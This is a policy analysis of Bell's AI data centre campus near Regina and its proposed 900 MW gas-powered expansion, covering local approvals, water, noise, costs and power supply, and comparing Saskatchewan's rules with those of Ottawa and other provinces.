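The government announced the project in March, then appointed four of the council members who would vote on it in April. The municipality needed a quorum to function, so someone had to fill the seats, and the appointees may have judged the project entirely on its merits. But the vote is weak evidence of local consent, because residents had not elected most of the council.

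### Noise, water and power bills

Residents' main objections were about noise, water and electricity. John Watson, Bell's group president, told reporters in August that the company's biggest problem was misinformation. 650 CKOM reported that in every cab Watson took, people thought the site would use "millions of litres of water".

Bell plans to use closed-loop cooling, which Moe compared to a car radiator. Fluid in sealed pipes carries heat from the computers to equipment that releases it into the outside air. The cooled fluid then returns to the computers. Trucks will bring the fluid to the site once, when Bell commissions the system, and Bell says it will not draw municipal water or groundwater for cooling, according to paNOW's *Premier Moe says Sask. families won’t pay* (2026).

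Many other data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, commonly using one or two litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 300 MW centre at full load would need between 2.6 and 5.3 billion litres a year. Bell expects to use about as much water as an office of 130 people. At 50 litres per person per working day, that is about 1.6 million litres a year, less than a thousandth of the evaporative figure. The office comparison probably describes the first phase, because Bell expects 280 to 500 operating staff once the expansion is complete. But even four times as much water would be little for a site of this size.

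Premier Moe said the centre would use less water than a hockey rink or a golf course. He gave no figures, but Bell's description makes the claim plausible. None of these assurances covers the gas plant for the expansion. Some gas plants need large amounts of cooling water and others very little, so the plant's water use will depend on its design, which Bell has not yet published.

Air cooling saves water, but it requires large fans that use electricity and make noise day and night. To limit the noise, Bell plans to put noisy equipment in acoustic enclosures, keep buildings back from the edge of the site and surround them with 4-metre earth banks. The development permit sets a limit of 72 decibels, which residents can hold Bell to. The buildings will be about 10 metres high, so their upper parts will be visible from a distance on the flat prairie, although Bell describes them as "hidden" behind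 the banks.

Bell repeats Harrison's argument that a large new customer helps limit power rate increases. Nobody outside the deal can check this while the price is secret.

Doug McKell, who owns land near the project, told Evan Bray's radio show that the size of the expansion had surprised residents, but that Bell had responded to their concerns. He said Bell had tested water, air quality, lighting and noise before the centre opened. Those results will provide a baseline if neighbours later complain about changes.

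### What Bell has committed to

The plan announced on 14 September would add as much as 900 MW, for a total of 1,200 MW. Bell's agreement with the province is a non-binding memorandum of understanding, according to Telecompaper's *Bell to expand AI Fabric data centre facility in Saskatchewan*. The memorandum provides for a Saskatchewan head office for Bell AI Fabric, the company's AI computing business.

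Two days later Harrison told Bray that the project was "going forward". Bell is more cautious on its own page, where it answers "No" to the question of whether the expansion is a done deal. It says it will not start construction until it has every approval and a contract with a tenant. Bell's answer is the better guide to whether the expansion will happen, since the company would be spending the money.

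In October, Smith (2026) reported in *Site plan for Bell AI data centre expansion near Regina revealed* that, according to documents filed with the Sherwood council, Bell wants to build up to nine more data centre buildings on 895 acres beside the first site between 2027 and 2030 or later. The application lists six buildings in the original plan, while reporters at the site have described four. The six may include support buildings or buildings that Bell has not started.

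The table shows what the expansion had and what it still lacked after the council's vote on 5 November.

| Requirement | Position |
|---|---|
| Provincial backing | Approval under the framework; non-binding memorandum |
| Zoning | Passed by the Sherwood council |
| Land | Conditional purchase agreements; the Farm Land Security Board must approve |
| Development agreement | Still needed from Sherwood |
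| Environmental assessment | Still needed from the province |
| Electricity | Bell is contracting with private gas-fired producers |
| Customers | Tenant contract still needed |

The missing tenants matter most because they would supply most of the money. Bell's $1.7 billion for the first phase is about $6 million per megawatt, or about $39 million once the tenants' hardware is included. The enlarged plan, at more than $50 billion for 1,200 MW, is about $42 million per megawatt, so the total almost certainly includes hardware that future tenants would buy. If Bell spent the same amount per megawatt as in the first phase, its own share of the added 900 MW would be about $5 billion, before the cost of power plants.

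Harrison called the plan a "$52-billion expansion", which could suggest that all the money is for the second phase. Prisciak (2026), in *Bell AI data centre project near Regina to quadruple in size*, described more than $50 billion as the total for the project, a reading that fits the cost per megawatt better.

Public revenue depends on the same tenants. Bell estimates that the "initial build" will bring in about $3 billion in provincial sales tax. The rate is 6 per cent, so Bell must be counting about $50 billion of taxable spending, the total for the whole enlarged plan. If no tenant buys computers for the new buildings, the province will collect only a fraction of the $3 billion.

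Bell expected less demand in the spring, when The Logic reported that the company thought it could sell 373 MW of data centre capacity through 2028, including the first phase near Regina. To fill the expansion, Bell would have to sell more than twice that much in additional capacity. Its parent, BCE, agreed in October to raise $2.45 billion by selling 49.9 per cent of a new company that will own its wireless towers. Hudes (2026) reports in *Bell’s data centre in Saskatchewan faces opposition* that a Scotiabank analyst expects proceeds of this kind to help pay for more data centre capacity. The sale would cover about half of Bell's estimated share.

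### Who supplies and pays for the added 900 MW

The province said on 14 September that Bell would keep its 300 MW from the grid but must supply the added 900 MW itself, under the "Bring Your Own Power" principle. Premier Moe repeated the point to reporters three days later, saying, "Saskatchewan families aren't going to pay for it."

Bell plans to hire private producers to build gas-fired generation for the data centre. The producers would recover their costs from Bell, which would presumably recover them from its tenants. If a tenant left early, Bell could end up paying for electricity it didn't need. Moe's promise would hold as long as SaskPower did not then take over the contract or buy the surplus at a high price.

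Harrison had said that companies would generate power "behind the fence", but Bell's application places the gas plant "at a location further from Regina". The government approved the expansion, so it evidently accepts power that an applicant arranges off-site. Other applicants could cite this as a precedent, especially those whose sites are too close to homes for a power station.

An off-site plant also conflicts with SaskPower's exclusive right to supply customers and its limits on who can use its lines. The province can resolve this by consenting, changing the terms, or having SaskPower buy and resell the power. Each option leaves open what Bell would pay for the lines. Bell's promise of "no burden on the grid" can't be tested until the province chooses an option.

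A larger risk is that the gas plant could fail and the new buildings switch to the grid. They would then need nearly three times the 332 MW that SaskPower holds in reserve. The campus will already have a grid connection for the first phase, so the agreement with SaskPower should specify whether the new buildings may ever use that connection.

At full load, 900 MW of data centre capacity would use about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, a third of what SaskPower sold in the province last year. Generating that much electricity from gas would emit between 2.8 and 3.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, depending on the type of plant. Building 900 MW of gas capacity would cost about $1.7 billion at the price per megawatt SaskPower has paid so far for its Aspen plant. That is as much as Bell is spending on the whole first phase, and it excludes spare units.

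In *Bell AI Fabric expansion is a missed opportunity*, the Pembina Institute, a clean-energy research group based in Alberta, criticised the choice of gas. David Pickup, its director of electricity, argued that Saskatchewan had some of the country's best wind and sunshine and that new gas plants risked raising emissions and electricity rates. The case on emissions is strong, but the case on rates is weaker because the institute's main Canadian example is a Meta project in Alberta, where it attributes the extra cost to grid connection policy. Saskatchewan households would be exposed to higher rates mainly through backup power and new lines, and that exposure depends on terms the province can still set. The institute also called 900 MW "nearly double" the capacity of Poplar River, the province's largest power station, but Poplar River's capacity is 582 MW, about two-thirds of 900 MW.

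Pickup's organisation reports that turbine costs have more than doubled since 2021 and that buyers wait more than four years for delivery. A producer that ordered turbines at the end of 2026 would receive them in late 2030 at the earliest, unless it already had a place in the queue. Bell hopes to start construction as early as 2027, so some of the new buildings could be ready well before their power supply.

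### The expansion and the six principles

Bell comfortably fits the framework's ownership principle, since the government has treated it as a partner from the start. The framework does not use the precise, stricter definition of Canadian ownership in provincial farmland law. That law generally limits a company to 10 acres unless it is wholly Canadian-owned and not publicly traded. BCE's shares are publicly traded, so Bell apparently needs an exemption to buy the land, which would explain why the purchase requires the Farm Land Security Board's approval.

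The sovereignty principle is hard to apply to a building without tenants. Carney called the project "the largest sovereign AI infrastructure in Canada", and Moe said it would keep Canadians' personal and financial information in the country. But who can be forced to disclose that information will depend largely on which companies run the computers. The government approved the expansion before Bell had found those companies, which shows that it was judging the site and Bell as the landlord.

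The province expects up to 500 permanent positions in data centre operations and power generation, about 100 in management, and another 3,000 indirect positions in security, logistics and maintenance. The total is three positions per megawatt, the bottom of Harrison's range. Moe told reporters that there would be "more than" 600 direct positions, but the province's estimate was up to 600.

Bell has long run telecommunications networks, but it had not yet opened the first data hall at Regina when the government approved the expansion. Officials evidently did not require experience running AI data centres at this scale. They may have considered the gas producers' experience as well as Bell's, but the government has not published its reasoning.

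The expansion satisfies the own-power rule in principle, but Bell has not yet shown that it can get the electricity. The government may have made its approval conditional on signed power contracts, but it has not announced such a condition.

The approval also shows how central intake can work for a favoured applicant. More than 30 companies were waiting when the government released the framework, and it announced its decision on Bell 18 days later. Officials can hardly have reviewed a $50-billion plan in that time, so talks with Bell must have started before the principles were public. Early talks are normal for a large investment, but they meant Bell could discuss its plan with the government while other applicants were waiting to learn the criteria.

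### The call for a moratorium

On 15 September, the NDP called for a moratorium on building hyperscale AI data centres. Cairns (2026) reported in *Housser blasts government for lack of consultation on AI data centres* that the party's energy critic, Sally Housser, repeated the call three days later and accused the government of refusing to consult the public.

The government did not pause anything, and the day after the NDP's call, Harrison said the project was going forward. Moe was more conciliatory, calling residents' concerns "fair questions" and the answers "fairly straightforward". When Harrison returned to the site on 1 October to show off the construction, Housser told reporters that the update showed a "lack of respect" (Cairns, 2026, *NDP critic says province’s Bell AI data centre update*).

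A moratorium on the first phase would have left buildings half-finished and put Bell's commitments to its tenants at risk. The expansion can't start yet, because an environmental assessment usually takes at least a year and Bell still has no tenant for it. A pause of a few months to write clearer rules would have delayed the expansion only slightly, though it might have made potential tenants nervous.

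### Regina, Standing Buffalo and the November vote

The campus lies outside Regina's boundaries, so the city cannot veto it. On 14 October, after nearly seven and a half hours of debate, the city council voted 5–4 to seek more information about the project's possible effects (Conroy, 2026, *Regina council backs closer scrutiny of Bell AI data centre expansion*). Taya Triffo, an organizer who spoke at the meeting, rejected the idea that critics were spreading misinformation, saying, "We're just trying to get some basic questions answered."

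Standing Buffalo Dakota Nation, about 75 kilometres northeast of Regina, also asked Bell for technical reports and approval records so that it could do its own review. Chief Rodger Redman made the request in October, writing that the campus stood on the nation's unceded traditional territory. Bell replied with information on water, cooling and power generation and offered to meet. The nation said important technical information was still missing (Bamhour, 2026, *Sask. First Nation says Bell AI data centre answers fall short*).

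Bell also told the nation that it had carried out the consultations the province requested. Under Canadian law, governments have the duty to consult Indigenous peoples, though they can delegate parts of the work to companies. If the province left Standing Buffalo off the list for the first phase, the province is responsible for the omission and can correct it during the environmental assessment of the expansion.

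The Sherwood council held a public hearing on the expansion on 5 November. It then unanimously passed two bylaws, one to rezone the 895 acres from agricultural to light industrial use and one to amend the municipality's community plan, according to the technology reporter Blake (2026) in *Bell’s Massive AI Data Centre Expansion Clears Key Vote Near Regina*. Councillor Kevin Chekay did not take part because he owns some of the land Bell wants to buy. Residents and First Nations representatives raised concerns about consultation and the environment, and protesters gathered outside.

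The four provincial appointees still made up most of the council, and elections were due the following Monday. Cairns (2026) reported in *NDP questions timing of rezoning vote for Bell AI data centre* that Erika Ritchie, the NDP's critic for government relations, objected that members the government had chosen were about to "pave the way" for later decisions. Her objection is a good one, because Bell could not start building for months and waiting a week or two for an elected council would have made almost no difference to the company. The elected members who took part also agreed, since the vote was unanimous, but that doesn't explain the hurry.

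The new council still has some power over the project, because Bell needs a development agreement with Sherwood before it can go ahead. Councillors can use the agreement to limit noise, traffic and lighting. Bell has already offered to use designated truck routes, pay for road upgrades the project requires and lease much of the land back to the farm families who are selling it. An outright refusal would be harder to justify now that the land has industrial zoning.

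The environmental assessment is the other main chance to change the plan, but its timing and scope are uncertain. Bell said in its application that the expansion needed a provincial assessment "before operations", which could allow construction to begin first. On its web page, Bell promises not to build until all approvals are in place. Harrison said the power-generation part of the expansion would need an assessment, which leaves open whether the nine buildings would be included. Harrison also said the original project had undergone an assessment, although the first phase had no provincial one.

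Bell did not mention a federal assessment in its application. A single new 900 MW gas plant would exceed the federal threshold of 200 MW, so it would normally need an assessment, although several small plants might not. Opponents can still ask the federal environment minister to order an assessment because work on the expansion has not begun.

### Construction

Work on the first phase has continued through the dispute. Bibic told financial analysts on 5 November that the project had brought more than 1,100 workers to the site. That is about twice the number reported on 1 October, but it may include people who had already finished their jobs. In March, the province promised at least 800 construction jobs, and Bell now expects up to 1,200.

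Bibic, Bell's chief executive, acknowledged the opposition on the same call but described people in and around Regina as "very supportive". He said Bell had signed on to the federal and provincial principles for data centres and would respect them when it builds and operates. Bell still expects to open the first data hall in the first half of 2027.

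## How Ottawa and other provinces treat data centres

Other Canadian governments also prefer Canadian owners or encourage data centres to supply their own power. Ontario proposed an ownership preference two weeks before Saskatchewan did, and Alberta gives priority to projects with their own generators. Saskatchewan stands out because it requires data centres to supply their own power and relies on principles that have no basis in statute.

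### The federal principles

At about the same time as Saskatchewan released its framework, the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles. BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework* set out the five expectations:

1. **Local benefits.** These should last, and can include jobs, training, research partnerships and access to computing.
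2. **Electricity costs.** Operators should pay the costs they create, protect the grid and, where required, contribute new supply.
3. **Water and environment.** Projects should protect local fresh water, with priority for efficient designs such as closed-loop cooling or the reuse of waste heat.
4. **Openness.** Developers should respect local approval processes and give residents independently verifiable information about noise, emissions, power and water.
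5. **Strategic value.** Projects should bring Canada investment, work for its suppliers and computing capacity.

Blakes considers the Saskatchewan framework largely aligned with this list. The two agree on local benefits and electricity costs, but the federal list has no preference for Canadian owners, and Saskatchewan's six principles do not cover water or information for residents. The federal approach to power is also more flexible. Saskatchewan requires generation, while the federal approach also lets a developer contribute storage or "demand flexibility", which means using less electricity when the grid is short of power.

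Foreign companies could sign the principles because there was no ownership test. Lexpert's *Canada establishes responsible data centre development principles* listed 23 signatories, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic from the United States, and Bell, Telus and Cohere from Canada. Cerebras and CoreWeave, the two tenants of the first phase of Bell's data centre near Regina, were not on the list, so Bell's signature does not cover the companies that will run the computers there.

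Signing the principles creates no legal duty. They have no binding definitions or penalties, and Minister Solomon said they did not add a federal review. BetaKit reported that he left it to provincial regulators to write rules with "more legislative teeth". Provinces and municipalities have the main authority over data centre development, so Ottawa could not simply have imposed the principles as a national permit.

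In *Statement from Stephen Legault*, issued by the campaign group Environmental Defence, Legault argued that voluntary principles leave loopholes that only regulation can close. The statement estimated that 30 proposed data centres in Alberta could double the province's electricity demand and add at least 24 million tonnes of emissions a year. In *Federal data centre framework sets right direction*, the Pembina Institute, another environmental group, was more supportive of the federal priorities but thought they depended on the provinces.

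The principles may be most useful to local councils. Tim Tierney, president of the Federation of Canadian Municipalities, called them "an important first step" in helping municipalities assess projects. Saskatchewan's rural municipalities have no guide of their own, so a council could use the five expectations as a list of questions for a developer. Standing Buffalo Dakota Nation could cite the fourth expectation when it asks Bell for the technical information it says is missing, but it could not use the principles to compel an answer.

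### Ottawa's call for sovereign data centres

Ottawa paid much closer attention to ownership when it invited proposals for large "sovereign" AI data centres. The call ran from 15 January to 15 February 2026 and sought projects that would serve a wide range of Canadian users, according to DLA Piper's *Government of Canada launches call for proposals* (2026). ISED offered successful applicants, at most, a non-binding memorandum to explore ways to get the project built, and applicants bore their own costs.

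Applicants had to state on the intake form whether a Canadian-controlled organisation would hold majority control of the project and whether all its data would stay in Canada. They also had to list their shareholders with percentage stakes and name any parent company. An applicant that answered "no" on control could explain why in up to 1,500 characters, which suggests that foreign control counted against a project but did not automatically exclude it. Torys listed ownership and control among several "sovereignty factors", alongside data residency and the use of Canadian vendors.

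The form also asked about tenants, where Saskatchewan's ownership principle has its largest gap. Applicants had to disclose who their intended clients were, who would have access to the facility and its data, and whether they would own the AI processors or rent space to tenants who brought their own. Federal officials would therefore learn whether an American tenant was going to run every machine in a Canadian-controlled building. Saskatchewan could ask applicants for the same information without changing its principles.

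Ottawa's preference is also easier to defend under CUSMA to the extent that it governs who gets public money, because CUSMA exempts subsidies from its national treatment rule. But a company that needs no federal help can ignore the call and build anyway.

On 11 May the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it and Telus, a Canadian telecommunications company that competes with Bell, were advancing work under the call.

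### Alberta's priority for projects with their own power

Alberta encourages data centres to supply their own power by offering faster approval. Its Data Centre Regulation gives priority to projects that bring their own generation, as Blakes notes, but developers can still apply to connect to the grid. The province advised companies that wanted the fastest approval to "go off-grid, go behind the fence and bring your own power", as quoted by JD Supra. A developer facing a four-year wait for turbines can therefore choose to wait for a grid connection instead, an option it does not have in Saskatchewan.

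Private generation is also simpler in Alberta, where companies compete to produce electricity and no Crown corporation has SaskPower's exclusive right to supply it. Mondaq's *Alberta doubles down on data centre mandate* described a ministerial mandate letter that set the goal of making Alberta the most attractive place in North America for data centre investment.

By November 2026 the government was adding restrictions. It had 70 proposals under consideration, according to Global News' *Alberta proposes data centre buffer zone near homes*, and residents had packed town hall meetings to object. On 18 November it announced Bill 42, which Government of Alberta's *New restrictions on data centres* (2026) presented as protection for communities, farmland, water and electricity bills. The bill and its supporting regulations would:

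- keep data centres of 10 MW or more at least 600 metres from the nearest home, unless a municipality sets a different distance in certain circumstances;
- bar them from irrigated land and from about 14 million acres of the best farmland;
- bring the use of water for cooling close to zero;
- make developers pay for their own power infrastructure, with no way to pass the cost on to other customers.

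In an emergency, existing Alberta rules require data centres to cut their electricity use before households do. A similar rule would help Saskatchewan, where nobody has said whether a data centre with its own power plant may use SaskPower as a backup.

The legislature passed Bill 42 on 1 December, but the government has not yet proclaimed its data centre provisions in force or published the regulations on which the 10 MW threshold and the 600-metre distance depend, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta passes data centre bill as debate over electricity costs continues* (2026). Projects already at a certain stage of construction may be exempt from some of the siting limits. Heather Sweet, the opposition's agriculture critic, questioned whether the rules would protect customers from the combined effect of many smaller projects. Ten 9 MW centres would use 90 MW in total, but each would fall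 under the threshold unless the regulations counted them together.

MacPherson (2026), in *Alberta's ‘Raise the Bar’ Data Centre Promises Missing from New Bill*, reported that the bill omitted almost all the specific protections the Alberta government had promised. That is a fair criticism of the text, but regulations can still add those protections, which would then bind developers, unlike Saskatchewan's principles.

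MacPherson also found that the bill moves authority over approvals from municipalities to the province. Alberta intends to make the Alberta Utilities Commission the main regulator for large data centres. Developers would deal with one expert body instead of a council with no experience of such projects, but residents would lose much of their influence over the decision. The commission does not approve every application, and it refused the gas plant for the data centre at Olds.

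### Meta's project in Alberta

Alberta has no ownership preference and has attracted a planned $13-billion Meta data centre north of Edmonton. The gas-fired plant that will supply it will cost another $4.6 billion, 650 CKOM reported. That is about 35 per cent of the data centre's cost, so the cost of private power evidently does not deter a company of Meta's size. Other American companies may follow. BetaKit reported that an Anthropic job posting suggested interest in building in Alberta.

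If Meta had applied in Saskatchewan, it would have had little trouble meeting the principles on power and experience, but it would not have been a preferred partner. If the province had turned it away, it would have lost both a data centre and a company that brings its own demand, since Meta builds data centres mainly for its own services and AI models. Bell's planned expansion near Regina is much larger but still depends on finding tenants.

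Alberta's open electricity market and gas supply would appeal to Meta under any ownership policy, so the comparison does not prove that Alberta won the project by ignoring ownership. The $13 billion is also not a measure of what Albertans will receive. If it includes computers made abroad, as the headline figure for Regina did, much of the money will leave the province.

Alberta gives up some control in return, because an American parent company will be able to decide who uses the computers and when to shut them down. The risk of disclosure to US authorities is hardly greater in Alberta than in Saskatchewan, because Bell's first tenants in Saskatchewan are also American.

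### Ontario's control over grid connections

Ontario controls data centres through their connection to the grid. A provincial law gives the government the final decision on which large users may connect. The Government of Ontario's draft *Data Centre Playbook* (2026), published on 13 August, proposed how to make that decision. Officials would first study a project's effect on the grid, taking into account any plan for on-site generation. They would then assess its value to the economy, its contribution to data security and digital sovereignty, and its benefits to the host community.

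Under the sovereignty heading, the draft stated that data centres should "preferably be Canadian-owned and operated". This is close to Saskatchewan's "preferred partners", but it usefully adds a preference about who operates a centre. That preference can apply to a foreign company that runs a building it does not own, although Ontario would still have to decide whether a tenant counts as an operator. Like Saskatchewan's wording, the draft is ambiguous about how much ownership matters. McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario launches Data Centre Playbook* took the draft to mean that only projects meeting all the headings would win approval, but "preferably" implies that a foreign-owned project could satisfy the sovereignty heading in other ways.

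Ontario gave the public 30 days to comment on its draft Playbook, a step Saskatchewan did not take. On 30 November, Ontario released the final version and announced legislation on electricity prices. Freeman (2026) reported in *Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more* that projects above 50 MW must meet the criteria if their application began on or after 3 June 2025. The energy minister, Stephen Lecce, would be able to attach conditions to a connection.

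The legislation would create a separate, higher electricity rate for data centres above 1 MW and allow surcharges for new power plants and lines. The Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines' *Economic and Strategic Assessment Framework for New Data Centres* (2026) proposed the rate for new centres in August, and the November plan extends it to existing ones.

Charging data centres more for grid power, rather than requiring them to supply their own, raises revenue that can help pay for the grid everyone uses. It also lets them draw on a large system with many power stations instead of building costly backup generators. But Ontario must have enough electricity to sell, or build more generation, and households are protected only if the government sets the rate and surcharges high enough. Saskatchewan largely avoids having to calculate those charges because it requires data centres to supply their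 own power.

The final Playbook also makes environmental performance a factor in approval, which the Pembina Institute welcomed in *Ontario data centre framework points Canadian policy in a constructive direction*. The institute cited modelling by the consultancy Dunsky in which a mix of renewables and storage in Ontario cost $126 per megawatt-hour, against $148 for gas with roughly equivalent service. For a 300 MW data centre at full load, the difference would be about $58 million a year. The figures are specific to Ontario and come from an advocate of clean energy, but they suggest that a developer with its own supply does not have to choose gas. Saskatchewan's principles have no emissions test, so they give such a developer no reason to consider alternatives.

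### Competition in British Columbia and refusal in Manitoba

British Columbia makes data centre and AI projects compete for power. Lexpert reports that on 30 January the government launched a selection process for clean electricity, and its utility, BC Hydro, called for projects that would support data sovereignty and AI adoption. Lexpert's account, written after Saskatchewan released its framework, named no winners.

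A competition suits a province with limited electricity, because officials can compare projects and get better terms from companies that want the same megawatts. It also limits growth to the power the utility offers. If price counted for too much, the richest foreign companies would tend to win, so the competition serves the sovereignty aim only to the extent that the scoring gives it weight. Saskatchewan cannot hold such a competition among applicants that bring their own power.

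On 4 June, Manitoba Premier Wab Kinew announced that a very large AI data centre near Île-des-Chênes, southeast of Winnipeg, would not go ahead. Jet.AI, from the United States, and Consensus Core, from British Columbia, were behind the project, which would have drawn part of its power from gas turbines. *Manitoba Premier Kinew says no to hyperscale AI data centre* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that Kinew saw little benefit to the province given the project's size, energy use and environmental impact. He did not object to AI data centres in general and expected Manitoba to have more of them, but he put projects on this scale in a different category.

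Saskatchewan would have found the partnership hard to classify, since one company was Canadian and the other American. Kinew's decision turned on whether the project's benefits justified its drawbacks, not on the companies' nationality, and a wholly Canadian applicant with its own gas plant would have faced the same question. The refusal spared Manitoba the emissions and energy demand, but the province lost the investment, and developers still don't know how large a project it would accept.

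Manitoba has since turned to taxation. In October the government said it would use a levy on data centres and cryptocurrency miners to lower utility rates, and predicted it would raise up to $20 million (Cole, 2026, *Manitoba says tax on data centres, crypto miners will be used*). At about $13 per resident, the levy would have a small effect on household bills. Still, Saskatchewan's framework does not require any such direct payment to the public.

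### The rules side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Government | Legal force | Ownership test | Power rule | Who decides | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa: principles | Voluntary | None | Pay own costs | Provinces and municipalities | Five general expectations |
| Ottawa: sovereign call | Non-binding memorandum | Canadian control is a factor | Show how the project will get power | Federal government | Yes |
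| Saskatchewan | Policy statement | Canadian owners preferred | Own supply compulsory | CIC and trade ministry; municipality for land use | Six principles without thresholds |
| Alberta | Regulation; new Act awaits proclamation | None | Own supply gets priority | Utilities commission, under the new Act | Partly; details await regulations |
| Ontario | Act; further legislation announced | Canadian owners and operators preferred (August draft) | Pay full cost, at a higher rate | Energy minister | Yes |
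| British Columbia | Utility selection process | Data sovereignty is an aim | Compete for clean power | Province and BC Hydro | Aims of the call |
| Manitoba | Decision on one project; planned levy | None cited | Levy to lower other customers' rates | Premier, in the June case | None cited |

Saskatchewan's loose principles let the government negotiate with each applicant and adapt quickly if turbine prices or trade relations change. Alberta and Ontario have to amend laws or regulations to do the same, and a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to design projects just below it. But Saskatchewan's flexibility also makes its policy less predictable for investors, one of the groups the policy is supposed to reassure.

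In The Canadian Press' *New Brunswick latest province with new rules for proposed data centre projects* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, said firm rules can make a province more attractive to developers. He said companies that build where there are no clear regulations risk a change in the rules halfway through a project. New Brunswick had just announced that it would reject any project that broke its new policy. Saskatchewan's rules are equally firm on power but less firm on ownership.
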